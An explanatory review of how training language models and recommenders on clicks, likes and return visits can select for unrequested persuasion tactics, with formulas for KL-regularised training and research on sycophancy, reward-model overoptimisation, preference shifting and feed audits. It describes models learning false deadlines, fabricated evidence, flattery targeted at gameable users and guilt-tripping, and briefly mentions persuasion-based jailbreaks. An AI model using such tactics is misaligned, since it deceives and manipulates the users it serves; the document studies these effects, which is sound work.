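# Persuasion tactics that generative models learn, unrequested, from clicks, likes and sales

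## What counts as a persuasion tactic that nobody asked for?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or write in a particular style, which requires some measure of success. That measure can come from human graders, from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs, or from the audience. A company that has a model write its advertisements knows which ones people clicked on, and a company that runs a chatbot knows which answers users liked and who came back the next day. An *engagement signal* is a recorded user response, usually a click, like, purchase, reply or return visit, that developers use as a training target.

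Engagement signals don't record how a model earned them. An advertisement may get more clicks because it describes the product clearly or because it falsely claims that stock is running out. Researchers have therefore asked whether models trained on these signals start using flattery, false urgency, invented details or guilt without being told to.

### From a click to a changed model

An online shop might use a language model to write its advertisements. The *baseline model* is that model before any training on data from the shop's customers. The shop shows each advertisement to some visitors and logs what they do. If an advertisement appears 2,000 times and gets 50 clicks, its *click-through rate* (clicks divided by the number of showings) is 2.5%.

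The logs cover only advertisements that ran, but training needs scores for many thousands of new texts. Engineers therefore use the logs to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the signal from the text. One common way is to give it two advertisements for the same product and adjust it until it gives the higher score to the one with more clicks.

The next step is *reinforcement learning*, which is training that makes outputs with higher reward more likely. The text-writing model writes several advertisements for one product, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the text-writing model's internal numbers to make texts like the high scorers more likely and texts like the low scorers less likely. This repeats over many products and rounds. A simpler method is to generate a batch of texts, keep only the winners and train the model to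 imitate them. This method needs no reward model if real clicks determine the winners.

Some experiments use only a *simulated audience*, in which language models play customers, voters or users and make choices in place of people. This is much cheaper, but real people might have chosen differently.

The reward is typically one number for a whole text. If the highest-scoring advertisements include "only two left", training makes that phrase more likely, along with everything else in them, even if it was false or nobody at the shop would have approved it.

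### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is the broadest of the three terms. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) use it for any process of influencing a person's beliefs or behaviour. They measure the persuasive effect as μ_T − μ₀, where μ₀ is how strongly the listener believes a claim at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ_T is how strongly they believe it after T rounds of talk. If a juror goes from 0.1 to 0.6, the effect is 0.5, whether a sound argument or a lie moved them. A *persuasion tactic* is likewise any recognisable way of getting someone to believe or do something, honest or not.

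A *manipulative tactic* is a persuasion tactic that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving good reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* make a similar distinction. They describe manipulation as mostly covert and often exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases, while persuasion is open about its aims, supplies accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. Persuasion may also appeal to emotion. A tactic can still do harm when people notice it, because they may be unable to resist it. Deception, which means presenting false or misleading information that leads people to a false belief, is one way to manipulate. A chatbot can also manipulate without making any false statements, for example by making a user feel guilty for leaving.

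Real examples are often harder to sort than these definitions suggest. "Sale ends Sunday", when true, is ordinary persuasion because it creates urgency but also gives the reader a real reason to decide by Sunday. If the shop starts an identical sale every Monday, each advertisement is still literally true, but the reader comes away with a false belief about next week's price. The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

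Telling shoppers there are "only two left" is plain deception if the warehouse holds 400, but useful if it holds two. Nobody can tell from the text alone which is the case.

Praise is harder to classify. If a chatbot calls a user's good poem good, the answer is true, but it is informative only if the chatbot would have praised a bad poem less. If it praises every poem, the praise is flattery even when the poem deserves it. To check for this, a researcher has to submit bad poems as well.

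### Catalogues of tactics

Counting persuasion tactics requires a list of them, and the oldest in common use comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. His book *Influence* (1984) sorted the methods of salespeople and fundraisers under six principles. People return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency), copy others (social proof), agree with those they like (liking), defer to experts (authority) and want what is rare (scarcity). Cialdini later added a seventh, unity, which is the influence of a shared identity. Each principle has honest uses. For example, a restaurant that is full every night can truthfully use its popularity as social proof.

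A second tradition comes from interface design. *Dark patterns* are designs, such as a subscription that renews itself or an opt-out buried in a menu, that mislead or pressure users into actions they might not otherwise take. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. An early academic taxonomy by Gray and colleagues sorts the patterns into five groups: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Mathur and colleagues found thousands of instances across about 11,000 shopping websites, and Di Geronimo and colleagues found at least one in 95% of popular mobile apps. In an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, subtle dark patterns more than doubled the rate at which people signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

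Under Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition of dark patterns, designers "knowingly confuse users", among other things. Nobody chooses each sentence a chatbot writes the way a designer chooses where a button goes, so Shi and colleagues define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent". They judge by the effect on users because outsiders often cannot establish what the developer meant. Their catalogue has eleven types in five groups: manipulation of beliefs, manipulation of engagement, manipulation of decisions, extraction of private data, and hiding of sources or limitations.

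Researchers most often classify persuasion in model-written text using the taxonomy from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024). Zeng and colleagues drew its 40 techniques from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing, including Cialdini's work, to study how persuasive prompts get models to break their safety rules. Some techniques are respectable, such as logical appeal, evidence-based persuasion and expert endorsement. Others are old sales methods, such as foot-in-the-door, where a small request prepares the way for a large one. The least respectable include threats and false information.

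Wei and colleagues adapted this list to study training. They split one broad entry, "exploiting weakness", into belief coercion, authority impersonation and procedural manipulation, bringing the total to 42 strategies. They class 11 of these as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, social punishment and creating dependency. In a *strategy audit*, a second language model reads each output and marks which strategies it contains. The warehouse problem arises here too, because a judge cannot spot an invented fact without knowing the real ones. Wei and colleagues address this by giving the persuading model a fixed set of evidence. Any claim the model presents as evidence counts as a fabrication if it has no basis in that set.

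### Three conditions and three look-alikes

An *unrequested tactic* meets three conditions. Nobody specified it in a prompt, a rule or a demonstration. It becomes more frequent as the model trains on the engagement signal. And it raises that signal, so outputs with the tactic score higher than comparable outputs without it.

Under the first condition, demonstrations also count as requests, which is easy to overlook. If the shop first trains its model on old advertisements by human copywriters that are full of false deadlines, it has in effect asked for false deadlines. The second condition requires comparing the trained model with the baseline model on the same prompts. The third rules out side effects of training. For instance, training often makes texts longer, and longer texts have room for more tactics, including ones that don't increase clicks. A tactic may also work on only some of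 the audience. A *gameable user* is someone who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback, such as a person who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for endorsing a bad decision.

Three other things can produce exactly the same sentence on a user's screen.

A persuasion tactic doesn't count as unrequested if the operator ordered it. For example, a companion app's hidden instructions may tell the chatbot to plead with users who say goodbye. Only someone who can read those instructions will know that the chatbot is following them when it pleads.

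**A tactic the baseline model already used.** Models often use persuasion without any training on clicks. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday multi-turn conversations, reports persuasive techniques throughout. Logical appeal was the most common in three of four subject areas (marketing, simple explanations and politics), while in mental health the models shifted towards emotional techniques. The mix hardly changed with the user's responses, which looks more like a habit of style than a plan for a particular listener. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) uses Zeng and colleagues' list of persuasion techniques to classify explanations that three models wrote for the second-best answer to commonsense questions. Depending on the model, logical appeal appeared in 58% to 78% of explanations and storytelling in 34% to 53%. Social proof appeared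 in at most 5%, and door-in-the-face (an outsized request that makes the next one seem modest) in none. Much of this is just arguing a case, and none of it would count as manipulative by itself. But anyone who audits only the trained model would attribute all of it to the training.

**An accidental factual error.** Language models sometimes state falsehoods that nobody intended. A model may write that a vacuum cleaner has a washable filter because most vacuum cleaners do. An isolated mistake like this is not a tactic, but training can favour some mistakes over others. If errors that flatter the product get more clicks than other errors, they will become more common. Wei and colleagues separate deception, where the model can recognise that its claim lacks support but makes it anyway, from hallucination, where it cannot, and they find both among the fabrications of their trained models. The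 three conditions do not depend on this distinction, because they concern how often a false claim appears and how it is rewarded. A falsehood that the model fails to recognise can therefore still be an unrequested tactic.

Much of the research falls into an intermediate case, where persuasion is requested but some of the tactics are not. In the main experiment of Wei and colleagues, the model plays a prosecutor who tries to convince a juror to convict. The reward is the juror's final belief minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers asked for persuasion but did not ask for invented evidence, and the reward had no term that penalized inventing it. Most advertising is similar, since advertisements are meant to persuade. In these cases more persuasion is expected, and only dishonest or coercive tactics can count as unrequested.

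### Responsibility, intent and effect

If a manager orders a false countdown timer, the manager is clearly to blame. Blame is harder to assign when a model learns to write one in training, because the engineers chose only the training signal and the customers only clicked. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people, who divided the blame between companies and developers, the model and the users themselves, and often called it shared or unclear. The company can be held responsible because it picked the signal, profits from the clicks and is best placed to inspect the outputs. It may not have been able to foresee what the model would learn, but that defence weakens as evidence accumulates that such training has predictable effects. The accusation against the company becomes closer to negligence than dishonesty, and depends on what it should have expected and checked for.

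Two important bodies of law judge persuasion largely by its effect. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that employs subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially ..." of people. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, adding two bans on sexual imagery but leaving this wording unchanged.

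Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so", such as a model that learns manipulative techniques because these "game" the human feedback it trains on. They add that a system may learn deceptive techniques simply because these improve its performance at its task, which is very close to the definition of an unrequested tactic. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and ordinary hallucination may too. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could read "purposefully" more strictly. The harm threshold is probably a larger obstacle to applying the ban. A false "only two left" on a cheap toaster will not cause significant harm, and would fall under EU consumer law, which has no such threshold.

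In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide (FTC, 2016). Neither part of this test refers to intent, so the FTC does not have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone. The FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* also covers implied claims and omissions, so it could apply to a sale that is advertised every week as ending on Sunday.

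The seller's knowledge can matter again when the FTC seeks money. *Letter to Sens Cantwell and Wicker re 13b Reform* (2021), from TechFreedom, a think tank that opposed wider powers for the agency, describes the most direct route then available. The FTC first had to win an order to stop the practice, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". That is harder to prove when no employee wrote the phrase. But because the standard is what a reasonable person would have known, a shop could probably not escape liability just by never reading its own advertisements.

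## Why would training on clicks or likes select for such tactics?

How common a tactic becomes during training depends on how often the baseline model uses it, how much reward it adds, and how far training lets the model move from the baseline. The formula relating these quantities shows that a rare tactic that adds modest reward can become common without anyone asking for it.

### From a small advantage to a common habit

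Developers rarely train a language model on reward alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that such training, if it fully succeeded, would produce a model that writes only its highest-scoring text, over and over. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the baseline model. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, Meta's model for writing Facebook ads, on a score learned from past click-through rates, minus penalties for drift and length.

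The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text, it takes the logarithm of the trained model's probability of writing that text divided by the baseline model's probability. It then averages these logarithms over the trained model's outputs. The result is zero if the two models are identical. Training looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence,

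where β is the price of drift. At the best possible model, shifting a little probability from one text to another brings no gain. That requires r(x) − β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) to be the same for every text x, and rearranging gives

π\*(x) = (1/Z) · π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Here x is one complete output, such as a whole advertisement. For a given prompt, the baseline model writes x with probability π₀(x), and the ideal trained model writes it with probability π\*(x). The reward is r(x), exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β means only a light penalty for drifting from the baseline, which allows large changes.

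Suppose 2% of the baseline model's advertisements contain a false deadline, and each scores 2β higher than an otherwise equal advertisement without one. Training multiplies the odds of a false deadline by exp(2), or about 7.4, from 2:98 to roughly 15:98, so about 13% of advertisements now contain one. With a scoring advantage of 4β, the odds grow about 55-fold and the share reaches about 53%.

If a company repeats the training, using each round's model as the next baseline, these factors multiply. Two rounds with an edge of 2β also lead to 53%. Five such rounds would take a tactic from one output in 10,000 to 69% of outputs, as long as the texts sampled for training include some that use it.

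A company can get a similar result without training by having the model write several drafts and publishing the one with the highest score. If drafts with a false deadline always score highest, the published text contains one whenever any of the n drafts does. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 8% for 4 drafts, 28% for 16 and 73% for 64. The usual formula for the resulting drift, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.2 for 64 drafts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats that formula as an upper bound, and the actual drift in this example is about 2.3, which is still more than the 1.4 from training with an edge of 4β.

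### What the formula favours

Neither the formula nor the engagement signal includes any information about how a text earned its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the general point that a performance metric specifies the goal but not which ways of reaching it are acceptable.

The formula also multiplies what is already there, so a text with a baseline probability of zero stays at zero. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in the share of outputs with any given trait:

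change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here p is the share of the baseline model's outputs that have the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over baseline outputs with and without it. For a sales tactic, p is seldom exactly zero, because language models are trained on many advertisements. A model's good behaviour at the start is therefore weak protection. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all their settings. They found that random variation in its replies was enough for training to pick out harmful ones.

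If a tactic brings no advantage, m₁ equals m₀ and its share stays the same. But the formula depends on correlation, so a phrase with no effect on readers will still spread if it tends to occur in advertisements that do well for other reasons. This is why the definition of an unrequested tactic requires a comparison with otherwise similar outputs.

A tactic can spread even if it lowers scores on average, as Shapira and colleagues point out. For example, a kind of guilt-tripping might lower the score by 1β in nine cases out of ten and raise it by 5β in the tenth. Its average effect is −0.4β, yet m₁ is about 15 times m₀ because the exponential gives great weight to the rare successes. The tactic's share would rise from 2% to about 24%. If engineers penalised drift ten times as heavily, its share would instead fall slightly. A check of average scores can therefore miss a tactic that strong optimisation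 will amplify.

They also tested whether scores predict if agreement will rise or fall, using prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several new replies then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. These general-purpose reward models had not learned from clicks, but the same arithmetic applies to any score.

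### Goodhart's law and the click

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Training on engagement relies on a chain of measures. The reward model stands in for clicks, clicks for purchases, and purchases for whether customers got something they wanted. Jiang and colleagues regard purchases per showing as the true goal, but used clicks because purchases are so rare that the data on them are much noisier.

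Researchers have closely studied the link between a reward model and the judgments it imitates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and then declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also consider the amount of data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted drift from the starting model. When data are the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

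In advertising, a company that tests its texts on real users would notice a failure at this link, because it would get fewer real clicks, but it would not notice a failure further along the chain. A false deadline can increase real clicks and purchases while leaving buyers worse off, and every figure the company tracks will look good. A more accurate reward model doesn't help, because it just predicts more reliably which false deadlines will get people to click.

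Jiang and colleagues added Meta's length penalty because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. This kind of repair works when the unwanted feature is easy to measure, as word count is. A program can't penalize false claims of scarcity in the same way unless it knows how much stock the seller has.

### Influencing the people who give the reward

A model that deals with the same people repeatedly can also earn more reward by changing them. Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. Their example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by learning what its users like, but also by making their tastes more predictable or driving away users who are hard to predict.

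In this literature, an *incentive* means only that some behaviour would raise the reward, not that the system wants anything. Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists, whether a given training method can respond to it, and whether the trained system acts on it. A recommender trained only on the next click may never learn to change its users, even though doing so would raise its reward.

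Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a way to look for such incentives before training, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the system's decision through some variable to its reward, the system may have an *instrumental control incentive*, a reason to influence that variable as a means to reward. For a recommender, the path runs from the chosen posts to the user's opinions and on to clicks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a missing path rules out such an incentive, but an existing path shows only that one is possible, since the influence may be too weak to matter.

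*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, so that changing the real user does not increase the reward. But the model must describe the original user, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly build such models from past click data, which already reflect how people reacted to being influenced. Removing the incentive may also not be enough. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reports that removing it in a simulated recommender slowed the change in users' tastes but did not stop it, because repeated exposure to a topic changes tastes whatever the reward.

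The online shop with a fixed reward model is already close to this remedy. Its customers' future tastes play no part in training, so the model isn't rewarded for slowly changing them. But the shop's logs record what people did after reading each advertisement, including any false deadline in it, so the model is still rewarded for misleading customers on the spot.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for when its actions can change people's preferences. Recommenders typically count each click as it comes, so each moment is judged by the person's preferences at that moment. A system that makes someone easier to please then gets credit for every satisfied click that follows, even if the person would have objected to the change beforehand. But always judging by the original preferences can lock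 people into views they would otherwise have outgrown.

### Short and long horizons

The *horizon* is how far ahead training counts rewards. It may end with the click for an advertisement, while for a chatbot it may cover one reply, a conversation or a month of return visits.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger of long horizons with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so makes him value such content, and each one it shows him after that earns 100 points. Its total is 100 points down after one step, back to zero after two, and 100 points up after three. The system therefore gains from changing what Bob values only if it looks at least three steps ahead.

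A longer horizon can also discourage such tactics, as in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example. A misleading headline gets more clicks today, but disappointed users click less later. A system that counts only the next click always picks clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow influence time to increase reward, but also makes the system count later losses. No single choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

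This suggests that different engagement signals favour different tactics. Training on clicks should favour false urgency and exaggerated claims, because the click comes before the reader finds out they are false. Training on return visits should discourage some of these tactics, but could favour making users feel guilty for leaving or emotionally dependent, which is rewarded only if they come back. A thumbs-up is similar to a click because, as Williams and colleagues observe, people may rate a reply before its bad consequences appear, or without seeing what the chatbot did.

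Developers may also train a model to seek longer-term rewards by accident. Krueger and colleagues built a small game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. Training counted only the current round's reward, and ordinary training produced agents that defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later, even though the reward rule hadn't changed. A chatbot company could create the same situation by training on single replies and then keeping whichever version retained the most users after a month.

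### Why a mixed audience rewards different treatment

The formula applies to each prompt separately, and prompts often contain clues about the user. Suppose flattering a bad decision raises the reward by 4β with the 2% of users who are gameable and lowers it by 4β with everyone else. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, flattery lowers the reward by about 3.8β on average, and training nearly eliminates it. If it can, flattery appears in 53% of replies to gameable users and about 0.04% of replies to the others.

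Across all users, flattery then appears in about 1.1% of replies, down from 2% in the baseline model, so an audit of the overall rate alone would show an improvement. Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in simulations where 2% of users were gameable. A model can learn it from any wording in users' messages that correlates with a better response to flattery, without having a concept of vulnerability.

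### Reasons to expect less

Training may spread honest tactics rather than dishonest ones, since honest tactics can also raise the reward. Suppose 20% of the baseline model's advertisements contain a useful product detail, 2% contain a false deadline and none contain both. If each feature has an edge of 4β, training raises the useful detail to 85% and the false deadline to only 8.5%, far below the 53% it reached without competition. The false deadline would need an edge of 6β to reach 41%. Which tactics spread therefore depends on how much each raises the reward relative to the others, which can only be found by measurement.

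People can also choose not to engage. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators compete for recommendations on a platform that optimises engagement. They can attract engagement with quality or with tricks, which take less effort but annoy users. Users ignore any content that would leave them worse off than doing something else, so a creator who uses more tricks has to offer more quality to compensate. The model predicts that quality and tricks will rise together, and the researchers found the same pattern in Twitter data. They also show that optimising for engagement can produce less engagement than optimising for quality would. But users in the model can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended content at random. The model also assumes that users can judge content before they consume it, and a false deadline prevents them from doing so.

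Random noise can also slow the learning of a tactic, but it doesn't cancel a consistent preference for it. An advertisement with 2,000 showings and a click-through rate of 2.5% has a random error of about 0.35 percentage points, so a tactic that lifts the rate to 2.75% would be hard to detect in a single comparison. Across thousands of similar advertisements, the errors largely cancel and the advantage becomes clear. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels in their preference data, gains still grew with the amount of data in the same way, though the fit was slightly looser.

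The drift penalty limits the effect directly. Doubling β turns an edge of 4β into one of 2β, so the false deadline reaches 13% instead of 53%. But the penalty limits only how far the model moves, and the reward still determines the direction. It therefore holds back useful and harmful changes alike. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, adding a drift penalty gave no measurable improvement in gold reward for a given amount of drift.

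Both sides expect training on engagement to make models more persuasive, so a rise in persuasion alone can't show which side is right. If training strongly selects for dishonest tactics, the trained model should use them more often than the baseline model does on the same prompts, and the gap should grow as optimisation gets stronger. The gap should be largest where readers can't check a claim before responding, and among users whose messages show that they are easily led. If the opposing forces are strong, most of the rise in persuasion should come from honest tactics. Dishonest ones should stay rare or fade once the training signal includes refunds, complaints and lost customers, and a moderate drift penalty should keep them close to their baseline level.

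## What did recommender systems show before models wrote the content?

A recommender system is a program that decides which existing posts, videos or products each person sees. Social media companies were training such systems on clicks, likes and viewing time well before language models could write a convincing advertisement. A recommender can pick posts that already use influence techniques, such as false deadlines, though it can't write them itself. People who see which posts get likes can then learn to write more like them. A recommender might also change its users in ways that make them easier to please. Researchers have studied which posts recommenders pick and how people learn from likes on real platforms, but most of the evidence on whether recommenders change their users comes from simulations.

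### Picking angrier posts

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of what the ranking favoured, with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

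The chronological list serves as a baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets under any ranking, so only the difference between the two lists is evidence of the algorithm's effect. The table gives that difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings in the chronological list vary.

| What participants rated | Algorithm's list compared with chronological list |
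|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets' content instead. Readers reported slightly more happiness after reading the tweets the algorithm chose, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because companies test rankings for their ability to bring users back.

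The last row shows that what engages people can differ from what they say they want. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, but participants in the study by Milli and colleagues wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones. The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common, so people apparently want some of the hostile material even on reflection.

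The audit provides little evidence about manipulative tactics because it measured emotions, and an angry tweet may be true and give good reasons for its anger. It also didn't test whether the recommender system chose angry tweets because of their anger.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later came closer to testing that in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. One group saw 91% less of this material than its control group, and its feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group saw 23% more than its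 control group, and its feelings cooled by 2.5 points. Northeastern University also gives about two points each way in its description of the version published in *Science* in 2025.

Engagement did not change significantly. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This fits poorly with the Twitter audit, where anger rose most among political tweets. The two studies measured different things about a year and a half apart, and X may have changed its ranking in between.

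Chhabra, De and Duskin (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger test on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which could reorder, remove or add posts. 9,386 people kept the study's browser extension installed for at least a week. The researchers report less polarization without a loss of engagement, which suggests that a platform can hold its users' attention without divisive posts. Training a system only on engagement does not favor that alternative, though. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalized ranking with rewards for engagement increased both polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

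In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users to X's own algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Hostility between the parties did not change.

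Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. An experiment that only switches a feed off can therefore miss the feed's earlier effects. But the political tilt is weak evidence about what training on engagement does, because a company that ordered such a tilt would produce the same feed. The researchers note that their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

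### Teaching people what earns likes

The Twitter audit may also understate the effect of engagement ranking. Its chronological list consisted of tweets by people who had had years to learn what the platform rewards. If they had become angrier as a result, both lists would contain the extra anger, and comparing them would not reveal it.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, 2021) looked for this kind of learning in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a classifier on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They tested whether the likes and shares a person received for outrage one day predicted how much outrage that person expressed the next day. They adjusted for how often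 people tweeted, how many followers they had, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets.

If feedback for outrage doubled, the person expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. For someone who writes four outraged tweets a day, that is about a tenth of a tweet more. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history on Twitter, as expected if they had done most of their learning earlier. It was also weaker for negative emotion in general, and absent in the less politically engaged of the two samples. But these data can't prove that the likes caused the change.

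Two experiments with 120 participants each tested how likes affect what people post. Participants chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, then saw how many likes it received. They did this 30 times. The researchers gave them an incentive to collect likes but never told them to express outrage. When outraged tweets earned more likes on average, participants chose them more and more often. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for half the participants, and those people learned to post neutral tweets. The reward determined which style people learned, much as it does when engineers train a model on an engagement signal.

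People also learned from what others posted. In a simulated feed where most tweets expressed outrage, participants mostly chose outrage on their first turn, before receiving any likes, and later feedback changed their behaviour less. On Twitter, users in more ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage and responded less to likes.

Professional creators have stronger reasons to adapt, and the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues describes what competition does to them. In one version, a user's benefit from a post is

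quality − tricks/t + α,

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is what the user would get from a post with neither. Since users ignore anything with a negative benefit, quality must be at least tricks/t − α. With t = 2 and α = 1, 6 units of tricks require 2 units of quality, and 4 units of tricks require only 1. Creators who supply exactly the minimum leave users no better off than if they had done something else, however good the content is.

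As a result, when all users are alike, making clickbait tricks harder to use lowers the average quality of content. Creators use fewer tricks, so they need less quality to make up for them.

The supporting data are weak. Immorlica and colleagues used ratings of tweets from Milli's Twitter survey. They measured tricks by the tweet author's anger and quality by the number of likes, and found a correlation of 0.13 between the two in the engagement-based feeds. Among non-political tweets in the chronological feeds, the correlation was practically zero. Likes are also a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes and had nothing to do with quality.

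### Changing the user

A recommender that plans ahead could also raise its reward by changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built a simulation to test whether reinforcement learning would find this strategy (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near either of two other points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone whose taste shifted there.

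The system trained on long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards one spot and earned total engagement of 7.49. A short-sighted system, trained only on users' next choice, shifted their tastes less and earned 5.71. Measured against users' original tastes, however, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. When the researchers added penalties for moving users away from their original tastes and from the way those tastes would have drifted under random recommendations, the long-term system's score by original tastes rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% less than without the penalties.

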